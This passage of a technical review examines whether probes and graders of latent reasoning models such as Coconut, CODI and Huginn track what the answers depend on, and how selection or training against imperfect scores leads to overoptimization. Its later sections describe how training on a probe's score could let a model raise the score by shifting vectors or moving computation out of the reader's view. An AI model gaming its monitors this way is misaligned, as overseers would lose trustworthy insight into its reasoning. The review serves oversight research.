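Wang and colleagues, who built the first reward models for Coconut, mixed each of its thoughts with Gaussian noise in increasing proportions. They used the GPT-2 version on GSM8K and sampled five answers per problem. Pass@5 is the share of problems for which at least one of the five answers is right.

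| Share of noise | Pass@5 (%) | Right answers out of five | Different answers out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.20 | 1.55 | 1.86 |
| 0.2 | 38.67 | 1.50 | 1.92 |
| 0.4 | 34.80 | 1.24 | 2.22 |
| 0.6 | 20.32 | 0.55 | 2.56 |
| 0.8 | 15.62 | 0.37 | 2.62 |
| 1.0 | 12.59 | 0.32 | 2.49 |

Some answers were still right even with pure noise, so they don't depend on the thoughts. Pass@5 overstates their share, because noise also makes the five answers more varied, which gives the model more chances to get one right. The average accuracy of a single attempt fell from 31% to about 6%, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues reported for a GPT-2 model trained to answer without any steps. The noise therefore probably disrupts the model as well as removing information.

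Most of Coconut's right answers on GSM8K therefore depend on something in the thoughts. The test doesn't show whether they depend on the numbers a reader finds there.

### The same patterns in models without latent reasoning

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, checked whether readable patterns are specific to latent reasoning. They trained Coconut and CODI on GSM8K and on ProsQA, the logic puzzles about invented categories, and compared them with models that lack some part of the method. The most useful comparison is a pause model, which goes through the same training stages as Coconut, but each thought position receives a learned vector that is the same for every problem, so no hidden state goes back in as input. Another model keeps Coconut's feedback loop but mixes up the order of the training stages.

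On ProsQA, Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's shifting probabilities as a search through several possible moves. The pause model produced the same pattern without a loop, while the mixed-stage Coconut with GPT-2 produced roughly the reverse. On arithmetic, vocabulary projections of the pause model's hidden states matched a correct intermediate result more often than projections of CODI's thoughts did. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps much less at later steps.

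A pattern that appears without the loop can't be evidence that the loop works as proposed. But the model might still use the pattern, so Aswal and colleagues also removed the thoughts and measured accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Base model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | GPT-2 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
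| Coconut, mixed stages | GPT-2 | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | GPT-2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause model | GPT-2 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | Llama-3.2-1B | 99.6 | 99.6 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| CODI | Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
| Pause model | Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 26.8 | 3.9 |

Removing the thoughts made almost no difference on ProsQA, which agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping test. On arithmetic, removing them usually hurt performance, but not in proportion to how readable they were. With GPT-2, the pause model's thoughts were more readable than CODI's, but it lost only 5 points without them, while CODI lost 16. The mixed-stage Coconut did better on arithmetic without its thoughts.

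Even a large drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses the content of the vectors it feeds back. The pause model with Llama fell from 26.8% to 3.9% without its extra input vectors, which are identical for every problem. It may need the extra positions for computation, or it may not have been trained to answer without them.

### Copying thoughts between problems

A better test of content is to copy hidden states from one problem to another. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a problem, then on a second problem with a different answer, and copied states from the first run into the second. They scored the result by how far the copied states restored the first run's output:

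$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The two KL terms measure the distance from the first run's word probabilities, one with the copied states and one without. A score of 1 means the copied states completely restored the original output, and 0 means they had no effect.

On ProsQA, copying the states at the question helped restore the output, but copying those at the thought positions restored none of it. On arithmetic with GPT-2, copying all the thoughts gave the strongest recovery in both versions of Coconut and in CODI, even though the question in the second run belonged to the wrong problem. Copying one thought had a small effect. With Llama, CODI's thoughts still restored much of the output. The text reports a negligible effect for Coconut's thoughts, although a figure caption lists Coconut among the models with strong recovery. A negligible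 effect fits the paired-problem test by Ouali and colleagues, in which the Llama version of Coconut rarely followed a swapped-in thought. That model seems to depend more on having the extra positions than on the particular numbers in them.

### Which part of a thought matters?

Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions within a thought that affect the answer. For each position they calculated how the training loss would change with small changes to the thought, and kept the directions $B_t$ that accounted for 95% of this sensitivity. They then scaled that part of the thought by a factor $\alpha$:

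$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + (\alpha - 1)\, B_t B_t^\top h_t$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the sensitive part, and values above 1 amplify it. In GPT-2, where a thought has 768 dimensions, the sensitive part on arithmetic averaged 127 dimensions for Coconut and 36 for CODI. Removing it lowered accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, removing the sensitive part did not lower accuracy, but amplifying it strongly in Coconut and the pause model changed more answers than amplifying random directions.

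The researchers conclude that use is a matter of degree, and that even the ProsQA thoughts have some influence. But they amplified part of the thought by a factor of up to 100. If an answer changes only under strong amplification, this shows that the thought can affect the answer, but doesn't show that it does so at its normal size.

The arithmetic result suggests limiting a probe to the sensitive directions, but these directions can change from one thought to the next. In the GPT-2 arithmetic models, the average overlap between neighbouring positions was 0.51 for Coconut and 0.27 for CODI, where 1 means the directions are the same. A probe trained on the second thought could therefore miss sensitive directions in the third.

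How much the thoughts change between positions also doesn't reliably show whether they matter. In GPT-2, thoughts with little influence barely changed and influential ones changed more, but this relationship did not hold in Llama.

### Single thoughts and shortcuts between them

A step-level signal needs evidence about single thoughts. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports tests that set one thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI, using GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, this changed 10–20% of answers or more for several models, while on CommonsenseQA it changed fewer than 10% for most. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and larger base models were less sensitive. The effect also depended on the thought's position and, for several models, peaked in the middle.

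The researchers traced influence between thoughts by zeroing thought $t$, reading out an answer at a later thought $s$, and measuring the change in the probabilities for the correct answer's words. In models that wrote out their reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence passed between neighbouring steps. Latent thoughts had many more connections that skipped positions, and in Coconut an early thought often had its main effect on the last thought.

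Step-by-step grading is harder when a thought can pass its result directly to a later one, bypassing those in between. If the second thought passes its result to the sixth this way, an error in the fourth may not affect the answer, and a correct fourth thought wouldn't show that the model had fixed an error in the second.

Another experiment used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. The researchers selected questions on which repeated runs gave both answers, and scored each thought by the smaller of the probabilities of yes and no, $\min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})$. The model's output probabilities strongly favoured one answer from early on, but a probe gave both answers considerable probability until the last thought. A supervisor relying on the probe would describe the model as undecided when its output already strongly favoured one answer.

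### Losing the connection during training

A model's answers can stop depending on its reasoning while its accuracy improves. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, followed this through training. They changed one premise in a ProsQA puzzle so that the other candidate became the right answer, and used a search program to verify the change. This worked for 405 of the 500 test puzzles. For an original question $x$ with answer $A$ and an edited question $x'$ with answer $B$, they measured how often a model that was right the first time followed the edit:

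$$\text{CFR} = \Pr\big(\hat y(x') = B \mid \hat y(x) = A\big)$$

During the second and third latent stages of Coconut's training with GPT-2, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while this rate fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. At the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy, the rate was 72.5% for written reasoning, 16.6% for Coconut and 3.8% for CODI. CODI had barely responded to the edits at any point in training. Coconut's rate also fell with Llama, by 42.3 points over the same two stages.

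On 345 matched examples, the Coconut checkpoint finally chosen was right 96.8% of the time when an edit preserved the answer and 20.9% when an edit changed it, so the models had not simply become worse at reading edited puzzles. The results fit a model that sticks to its original answer, since a model that ignored edits would also do well when they preserved the answer.

Because that test changes the question rather than the thoughts, Jin and colleagues also replaced all of Coconut's thoughts with noise of the same length as the originals. They did this for ProsQA and two versions of GSM8K, one with two answer options and one where the model had to write the number.

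| Task | Answers changed, early in training (%) | Answers changed, late in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K with two options | 31.6 | 10.1 |
| GSM8K with open answers | 64.1 | 87.4 |

The levels aren't directly comparable across formats, since even a random choice between two options would often leave the answer unchanged. But the trends went in opposite directions on the same maths problems. Coconut was also more accurate than written reasoning in the two-option version (86.8% against 82.8%) but less accurate in the open version (35.6% against 44.6%). A supervisor who chose a latent model for its accuracy on multiple-choice questions could therefore get one whose latent thoughts have little effect on its answers.

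On ProsQA, the rate of following edits fell most when training removed the third written step. Delaying that removal by six epochs delayed the fall by six epochs, which suggests that the removal caused it. Jin and colleagues then trained each thought to predict, through the model's output layer, the first token of the concept that the replaced step had reached. When this supervision began at the first latent stage, the final rate was 30%, compared with 10% under standard training. Written reasoning still had a far higher rate.

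### When the replacement is unnatural

How much a thought seems to matter can depend on what replaces it. Jin and colleagues tested the Llama version of CODI on ProsQA. Replacing all six thoughts with zeros changed 36.91% of answers. Replacing them with the average thought for each position changed 0.39%, and replacing them with noise of the usual length changed 1.40%.

The average thought contains nothing specific to the problem, so this replacement should also have changed many answers if CODI had been using problem-specific information in its thoughts. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the model received in training, and the later layers can respond to it arbitrarily. Zeroing a thought can therefore change the answer even if the thought carried no information needed to solve the problem, so the 36.91% mostly measures how much an unfamiliar input disrupts the model.

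*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* measures its flip rates by replacing latent thoughts with zeros, which the researchers acknowledge can push the model outside its normal range. They also compared six replacements in the Llama version of CODI on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The patterns across positions were similar, but gentler replacements changed fewer answers, so the ranking of the thoughts is more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

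The other replacements have problems too. The average thought keeps whatever all thoughts share, so a test that substitutes it would miss the effect of a flaw present in every thought. A thought from another problem is natural on its own but may conflict with the question in a way that never occurred in training.

Interventions can also make a thought seem less important than it is. Aswal and colleagues point out that a model may have two ways to reach an answer and use the second when researchers remove the first. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model can do without the thought, but the model may still have used it in the original run.

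Agreement between different interventions is more convincing than any one of them, and there is a lot of agreement on ProsQA. Using Coconut with GPT-2, Jin and colleagues copied thoughts between original and edited versions of the puzzles, so the replacements were real thoughts about nearly the same question. Copying the first two thoughts changed two of 2,430 answers, and copying all of them also changed two.

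### Using a reading to steer the model

If the model uses what a reader identifies, changing the thought based on that reading should change the answer predictably. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, using Coconut and CODI on models with three to eight billion parameters.

They first trained a linear map from latent thoughts to the hidden states of a model at the end of each written step. During reasoning, they then moved the latent thoughts part of the way towards the states the map predicted for written reasoning, without changing any weights. This raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points across GSM8K, GSM8K-Hard, SVAMP and StrategyQA. On GSM8K, for example, CODI with Qwen3-8B rose from 62.1% to 63.5%.

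They also tried four other edits, such as turning an early thought towards a vector taken from a similar example. Accuracy rose in all 120 combinations of edit, reasoning method, model and benchmark, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points. This consistency is good evidence that the thoughts can affect the answer in these models. But the gains are small, and the accuracy tables compare each edit only with leaving the thoughts alone, so they don't show whether a random change of the same size would have helped. One edit follows the gradient that makes the correct answer more likely, and a supervisor facing a new problem wouldn't know that answer. The linear map doesn't need the answer in advance, so it is better evidence that the thoughts can be read.

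The edits also don't show that the model normally relies on its thoughts. When Chang and colleagues removed all of them, only 10.7% of answers changed. Turning one early thought towards a chosen answer changed 21.5%, and a gradient step changed 24.1%. So a small, targeted edit can change answers that would have stayed the same without any thoughts. Replacing one problem's thoughts with another's changed just 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. The researchers interpret a modest shift towards the other problem's answer as a transfer of the reasoning plan, but the swap rarely changed the final answer.

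### Where the readings have been shown to matter

The table combines these results with those from the earlier tests of vocabulary projections and decoders.

| Model and task | What a reader finds | Effect of changing the thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut with GPT-2, open arithmetic | Inputs and intermediate results | Large, and copied thoughts carry information about the answer |
| CODI with GPT-2 or Llama, open arithmetic | Mostly intermediate results | Large, and copied thoughts carry information about the answer |
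| Coconut with Llama, open arithmetic | Some intermediate results | Large when researchers remove the thoughts, small when they copy them |
| FLaRe with Llama, open arithmetic | Decoded equations | The answer often follows a swapped-in thought |
| Coconut and CODI, ProsQA | A search-like pattern, clearest in Coconut | Almost none, except with unnatural replacements |

For ProsQA, the readable pattern was only correlated with the answer, so grading it would mean grading an apparent search that the answer doesn't depend on. The evidence for CommonsenseQA is less clear. Zeroing a thought changed some answers, but none of these studies linked those changes to a readable claim.

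Open-ended arithmetic is the best case for a supervisor, particularly with CODI or the GPT-2 version of Coconut. Even there, most of the evidence shows separately that the thoughts contain readable results and that the answer depends on the thoughts, which doesn't establish that the answer depends on those results. The paired-problem test connects the two findings more closely, although even FLaRe passed both halves of it on fewer than half of the pairs. A swap also replaces everything in the thought, so the number that the reader found may still not be what changed the answer.

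For Maya's problem, the decisive test would still be to change only the 13 and see whether the answer changes to match. But if the answer stayed at 23, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might not use the number, or the edit might have changed only the copy that the probe reads and missed another copy that the model uses.

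## What does selecting on an imperfect score do?

A supervisor can use a score without knowing which numbers in a thought the model relies on. The simplest way is best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the model's weights. But the trajectory with the highest score may be the one whose score is most inflated. If a latent model makes 16 attempts at Maya's pencil problem and one that ends in 23 gets an inflated score, selection can pick it over every attempt that ends in 25.

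### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a trajectory's score is its true quality $Q$ plus an error $E$, where $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$. This is a simplification, since an answer is either right or wrong, but it shows how selection acts on errors. Only errors that differ between attempts at the same question matter, because an error shared by every attempt doesn't change their ranking.

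Let $a_N$ be the average of the highest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for 16 draws. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$, so the winning score is on average $a_N$ times that. Quality and error contribute to it in proportion to their variances:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{win}}] = \frac{a_N\, \sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[E_{\text{win}}] = \frac{a_N\, \sigma_E^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

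If true quality and the score's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 attempts is on average 1.77/√2, or 1.25, standard deviations better than a random attempt, and its score is too high by the same amount. If the error's standard deviation is 3, the true gain falls to 1.77/√10, or 0.56, and the score is too high by about 5. The true gain is then about a tenth of the 5.6 standard deviations by which the attempt's score exceeds the average.

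More attempts increase the gain and the inflation in the same proportion. So when errors are normally distributed, selection never makes the average result worse, though most of the increase in score can be inflation.

### Rare, very large errors

Heavy-tailed errors are usually small, but they are huge far more often than they would be under a normal distribution. When a scorer has such errors, a very high score usually comes from a huge error, and the selected candidate may be no better than average.

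A hypothetical scorer ranks 99% of trajectories perfectly, but a fault places the other 1% above all the rest, in random order and regardless of quality. The table compares this scorer with the ones above by the average true quality, in standard deviations, of the trajectory each one selects.

| Attempts | Perfect scorer | Normal error, equal spread | Normal error, three times the spread | Rare, very large errors |
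|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 0.74 | 1.23 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

With four attempts, the faulty scorer is almost as good as a perfect one. Its results peak at around 20 attempts. With 256, there is a 92% chance that at least one attempt triggers the fault, and selection is then little better than picking at random. If the attempts that trigger the fault are worse than average, selection can do worse than random.

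### Overoptimization in text models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall in models that write text. Human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used them to choose the best of $n$ responses, and scored the chosen responses with the large model. As $n$ grew, the large model's score, which served as the true score, first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimization.

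They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which describes how far the selected responses have moved from the model's usual distribution. For best-of-$n$ it has a simple formula, and the true score $R$ followed a curve in its square root $d$:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad R = d\,(c_1 - c_2 d)$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the reward model, and the curve peaks at $d = c_1 / 2c_2$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to $n$ = 1,000, then confirmed it with a test up to $n$ = 60,000. Larger reward models made the decline less steep, and more training data also improved true scores.

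They point out that independent normal errors can't cause the decline. They think the main cause was that reward models fail on responses unlike their training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the height of the peak depends on the amount of training data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and found the number of candidates at which each scorer did best. The true gain at that number grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest scorer, this formula fitted hardly better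 than $\log M$ (an R² of 0.992 against 0.990), so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth was clearly slower than $\sqrt{M}$.

This growth is very slow. If the curve continued, it would take about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000. Latent reward models may face similar diminishing returns, and they need new training data for every reasoning model.

Aouad and colleagues could find each peak because they had the judge's scores. A supervisor with only the imperfect score would see that score keep rising after the true quality had started to fall.

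### A softer selection rule

Du and colleagues don't always take the trajectory with the highest score. Their method samples $N$ trajectories from Huginn, notes the highest score $r_{\max}$, and picks one of the trajectories at random. It accepts a trajectory with score $r$ with probability

$$\phi = \exp\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

and otherwise picks again until it accepts one. With $\beta$ = 0.1, it accepts trajectories scoring 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with probability 1, 0.14 and 0.02. If these were the only candidates, it would end up with the first about 87% of the time, the second 12% and the third 2%. With $\beta$ = 1, the shares would be 40%, 33% and 27%.

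The rule used by Du and colleagues produces the distribution that maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the distribution the trajectories were sampled from. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the choice closer to what the model would normally do. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the rule accepts only the top trajectory and becomes best-of-N. They argue that this works well only if the scorer is nearly perfect, because otherwise the method may exploit the scorer's mistakes.

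The softer rule protects against large errors partly because the Huginn classifier's scores can't exceed 1. With $\beta$ = 0.1, a bad trajectory mistakenly scored 0.99 is only about 2.5 times as likely to be selected as a good one scored 0.9, whereas best-of-N would always pick the bad one over the good one. LatentRM's scores have no upper limit, so a huge error on one thought could determine a trajectory's total.

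Du and colleagues also prove that if every score is within $\epsilon$ of its correct value (1 for a right trajectory, 0 for a wrong one), the method's accuracy is within $\sqrt{4\epsilon/\beta}$ of what a perfect scorer would achieve under the same rule. With $\beta$ = 0.1, this limit reaches 100 percentage points at $\epsilon$ = 0.025, so it guarantees nothing unless every score is closer than that to its correct value. They infer from the classifier's high AUC that $\epsilon$ is small. But a few badly wrong scores would make $\epsilon$ large while hardly lowering the AUC, and selection is most likely to pick out those scores.

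Aouad and colleagues tested the same kind of weighting on text responses. The peak again grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which suggests that a softer rule still needs a well-trained scorer.

### Do the curves for latent models turn down?

Du and colleagues report that accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of trajectories from 1 to 20. Every value of $\beta$ they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, beat the unaided model. At 0.001, the method accepts a trajectory scoring 0.01 below the top one about once in 22,000 tries, so it is nearly the same as best-of-20. Selection this strict, which they warn against, therefore still helped, although it may have helped less than a softer version.

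Another of their results suggests that exploitation was limited. They tried a majority vote weighted by the classifier's scores, in which one inflated score has less influence. If the highest scores had often been mistakes, this vote should have done better than their rule, but on GSM8K it did slightly worse, at 37.5% against 38.5%.

The process reward model that Wang and colleagues built for Coconut comes closest to showing a decline in accuracy with more attempts. With its hard-label score, accuracy fell from 33.36% with 16 attempts to 32.83% with 32, a net loss of seven problems out of 1,319. Chance could explain a drop of this size. If doubling the attempts changed the outcome on 50 problems, with gains and losses equally likely, a difference of about seven would be typical.

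The benign model with normal errors also predicts only a small rise here. Going from 16 to 32 attempts raises $a_N$ by 17%, which would increase the scorer's gain over a single attempt from 30 problems to about 35. A test of this size can't reliably distinguish a gain of five problems from a loss of seven.

The other scores don't show a consistent decline. With 32 attempts instead of 16, selecting with the outcome reward model solved 13 fewer problems, while selecting with the process reward model's soft-label score solved 12 more. For all four ways of combining the thoughts' scores, the number of problems solved rose with soft labels and fell with hard labels. These eight results are much weaker evidence of a pattern than eight separate experiments would be, because each set of four reuses the same six scores per attempt.

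You et al. report that accuracy with LatentRM kept rising with the number of attempts on all three arithmetic datasets, averaged over three runs. In their test with varying numbers of thoughts, accuracy rose from 33.81% with four attempts to 33.95% with eight and 34.04% with 16. Going from four attempts to 16 solved only about three more problems.

The beam search may be more sensitive to scoring errors than its sample size suggests. With a budget of 16, it keeps four partial trajectories and extends each in four ways, so after the first thought it discards 12 of 16 candidates at every step. It can't recover a good trajectory that it discards because of a low early score. Best-of-N adds up all six scores before it discards anything, which lets some of the errors cancel out.

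This fits the suggestion from You and colleagues that noisy early scores explain beam search's weaker results on GSM8K-Hard. They didn't test it directly, but one could keep every candidate until the third or fourth thought and see whether the disadvantage disappears. If it did, that would show that early scores are unreliable, but it wouldn't show that stronger selection makes the results worse.

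### What a few dozen attempts can show

These results show that selecting among a few dozen attempts usually helps a little, but they are much weaker evidence about stronger selection. On the KL scale, selection strength is 2.0 for best-of-20 and 2.5 for best-of-32, compared with 8.0 for the 8,192 responses that Aouad and colleagues sampled and 10.0 for the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues used.

Even these figures overstate how much choice the scorers had. Wang and colleagues found that 32 attempts by Coconut gave only 3.17 different answers on average. On 94% of SVAMP questions, Huginn's 20 attempts were all right or all wrong, so no scorer could change whether the selected answer was right.

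A rare fault could easily go unnoticed in tests of this size. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 has a fault that always gets it selected and its answer is always wrong. With 32 attempts per question, the fault would appear on about 3% of questions, or 42 of the 1,319 in GSM8K. Coconut would have got about two-thirds of those wrong anyway, so the fault would reduce the number of correct answers by around 14, or one percentage point. With 1,000 attempts per question, it would appear on 63% of questions.

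The results, which show a slight dip with 32 attempts but no clear downturn, therefore don't establish whether latent reward models would hold up under stronger selection. Best-of-N also tests a scorer only on trajectories that the model already produces. Training the model against the score could lead it to produce new trajectories that the scorer overrates more often.

A much stronger test of selection would be feasible on GSM8K. Because its answers are known, no large model would be needed as a judge. At the speed You and colleagues reported, 1.7 seconds for 32 attempts, generating 8,192 Coconut attempts at each of 128 problems would take about 16 hours on one graphics processor. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues reduced noise by averaging over all possible sets of $N$ responses from a larger pool. Doing the same here would show much more clearly whether accuracy with a latent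 reward model keeps rising, levels off or falls as $N$ grows.

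## What happens when the reader's verdict becomes the training reward?

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the model, so a supervisor who loses confidence in a scorer can stop using it. Training on the score changes the model's weights, and every later latent thought comes from the changed model. The score will usually go up, because training reinforces whatever raises it, but a higher score can mean three different things.

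The reasoning may have improved. Suppose the model working on Maya's pencils used to carry forward 13 as the result of 24 − 9 and now carries forward 15. A probe for correct subtraction should then give the thought a higher score.

The vectors may have shifted in a direction that the probe associates with correct subtraction, which would raise the score even though the reasoning is the same and the model still works with 13.

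Or the calculation may have moved to a part of the model that the reader doesn't cover. In that case, the thought contains a correct 15 that nothing depends on, and the model gets its answer from a subtraction it does in a later thought or in the layers that write the answer.

### Why the text may not change

When a grader reads written reasoning, its score can rise only if the words change, and a person can compare the new words with the old ones. A latent thought can change without any such record. If $p$ is a linear probe's score for a thought $z$, and $w$ contains the probe's weights, the gradient of the score is

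$$\nabla_z\, \sigma(w^\top z + b) = p(1-p)\, w$$

The score therefore always rises fastest along $w$. Part of $w$ may lie in directions that affect the answer, and the rest in directions that hardly do. Moving the thought along that second part raises the score but hardly changes the answer.

Those directions can make up most of the space. In Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 arithmetic models, the sensitive part averaged 127 of a thought's 768 dimensions for Coconut and 36 for CODI. If a probe's weights pointed in an unrelated direction, about 83% of their squared length would fall outside the sensitive part in Coconut, and 95% in CODI. These figures only indicate how much room there is, because a useful probe probably overlaps with the sensitive part more than an unrelated direction would, and training adjusts the model's weights instead of moving each thought freely.

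Coconut and CODI pass their thoughts forward as continuous vectors, so a developer could backpropagate the probe's gradient through the thoughts and into the weights. Reinforcement learning can raise the probe's score without that gradient, though more slowly, by sampling several trajectories and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

A reader rarely covers everything, so the calculation can move to a part it doesn't check. Suppose the reward combines a right answer with a probe's score for the third thought. Later thoughts still have access to the question, so the model can work out the result in the fourth thought and use the third only to get a good score from the probe.

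Developers often limit unwanted changes with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from a reference model. A talk published by FAR.AI, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, describes a proof that staying close to a reference can raise the true reward even when nobody can measure it. But a penalty computed from the probabilities of written words doesn't constrain latent thoughts. If the model and the reference give written words the same probabilities, the penalty is zero, however different their latent thoughts are. The penalty could include latent thoughts if the model drew them from a probability distribution, but standard Coconut and CODI have no such distribution.

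### Rewarding Huginn's decoded states

*LSRL* (Ren, 2025) uses a reader's verdicts to train a latent reasoning model. It runs Huginn with eight passes instead of the usual 32 and decodes the state after each pass into a text snapshot. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, grades each snapshot from 0 to 2, separately for quality and progress. By contrast, the reward in Latent Thought Credit comes from final answers and uses no learned reader of the thoughts.

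For each problem, Huginn makes eight attempts. Ren rescales the grades within that group so that they run from 0 to 1, giving $\hat q_k$ for quality and $\hat p_k$ for progress at snapshot $k$. The reward is then

$$R_k = 0.5\,\hat q_k + 0.5\,\hat p_k, \qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{k=1}^{8} 0.99^{\,k-1} R_k, \qquad R = 0.7\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y = y^*] + 0.3\,R_{\text{proc}}$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's final answer and $y^*$ the correct one. GRPO makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Training used only 500 GSM8K problems and updated small matrices added to the recurrent block, equal to 0.17% of the model's parameters. The output layers that decode the states stayed fixed, so any change in the snapshots came from the states.

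Under Ren's formula, the grader's scores can outweigh the correctness of the answer, unless the code divides the process reward by eight. Ren calls the formula outcome-dominant because it weights the outcome at 0.7 and the process at 0.3. But the process reward is a sum over eight snapshots, not an average, so it can reach 7.7, and 30% of that is 2.3. A right answer adds only 0.7. An attempt with a wrong answer and an average snapshot reward of 0.6 would earn about 1.4, while one with a right answer and an average of 0.2 would earn about 1.2.

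Rescaling can also magnify small differences. If the quality grades for eight attempts all fall between 1.2 and 1.3, the highest still becomes 1 and the lowest 0, as they would if the grades were far apart.

The method adds the step rewards together before it updates the model, although Ren describes it as rewarding every latent step. Every part of an attempt gets the same credit, so a good fifth snapshot doesn't reinforce the fifth pass in particular.

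### What the grader rewards

The grader knows the correct final answer. Its instructions tell it to extract an answer from each snapshot, compare it with the correct one, and base the progress grade largely on the result. From the second snapshot on, the rule is:

| Answer in the previous snapshot | Answer in this snapshot | Progress grade |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.7–2.0 |
| Right | Right | 1.1–1.3 |
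| Wrong | Wrong | 0.7–1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0–0.3 |

The progress grade is a poor measure of whether a step is valid. On Maya's problem, a snapshot that stops after correctly working out 24 − 9 = 15 would probably count as wrong because it doesn't contain the answer, 25. A snapshot that reaches 25 through two errors, 24 − 9 = 13 and 13 + 10 = 25, counts as right. The quality grade might penalize those errors if the grader noticed them, but the progress grade mostly rewards the model for stating the right answer early.

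The snapshots may not be translations of the states either. The output layers turn one state into probabilities for one token, so writing a paragraph requires more computation after that token. In the example Ren prints, each snapshot starts the problem again instead of continuing from the one before. The snapshots resemble answers Huginn might write after one pass, two passes and so on. Grading such answers shows what the model can do with a given amount of computation. This is useful to know, but it is different from judging an individual step of the model's reasoning.

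### Accuracy before and after training

The table gives accuracy in percent. MATH contains competition problems, and MathQA contains multi-step arithmetic questions. The training set had no problems from either.

| Model | Passes | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 13.49 | 5.61 | 24.07 |
| Outcome reward only | 8 | 14.54 | 6.32 | 24.62 |
| Outcome and process reward | 8 | 17.76 | 6.94 | 26.13 |
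| Before training | 32 | 24.87 | 11.24 | 27.97 |

On GSM8K, adding the process reward was worth 3.22 points more than outcome reward alone, or about 42 problems if Ren used the full official test set of 1,319. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1454 \times 0.8546 + 0.1776 \times 0.8224}{1319}} \approx 0.0143$$

or 1.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 6.0 points, so the luck of the test questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Both models answered the same questions, and if they tended to get the same ones right, the error would be smaller.

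Variation between training runs is a larger worry, because reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different models from different random seeds, and Ren reports one figure per method without error bars. Neither 14.54% nor 17.76% corresponds to a whole number of the official test set's 1,319 problems, so the figures may be averages or may come from a different test set.

Ren credits the process reward with about 75% of the improvement over the untrained model. That share is very uncertain, because the 1.05-point gain from outcome reward alone is smaller than its standard error of about 1.3 points. Ren also mentions two quantitative diagnostics that support the credit given to step rewards, but doesn't report their results.

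With four passes instead of eight, the gain disappeared. GSM8K accuracy was 8.36% before training, 8.01% with outcome reward and 8.59% with both rewards. Ren's explanation is that four passes don't produce enough meaningful reasoning to grade. The change in grades during training would help to test this, but Ren doesn't report it at either depth. If the grades rose while accuracy stayed flat, the snapshots would have scored better with the grader without leading to better answers.

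### Fluent snapshots and better reasoning

The printed example is about John, who chops down 30 trees and makes 25 planks from each. Each table takes 15 planks and sells for $300, and he pays $3,000 for labour, so his profit is $12,000. Before training, the first snapshot was meaningless filler. After training, it contained the correct count of 750 planks, and the last snapshot gave a correct worked solution.

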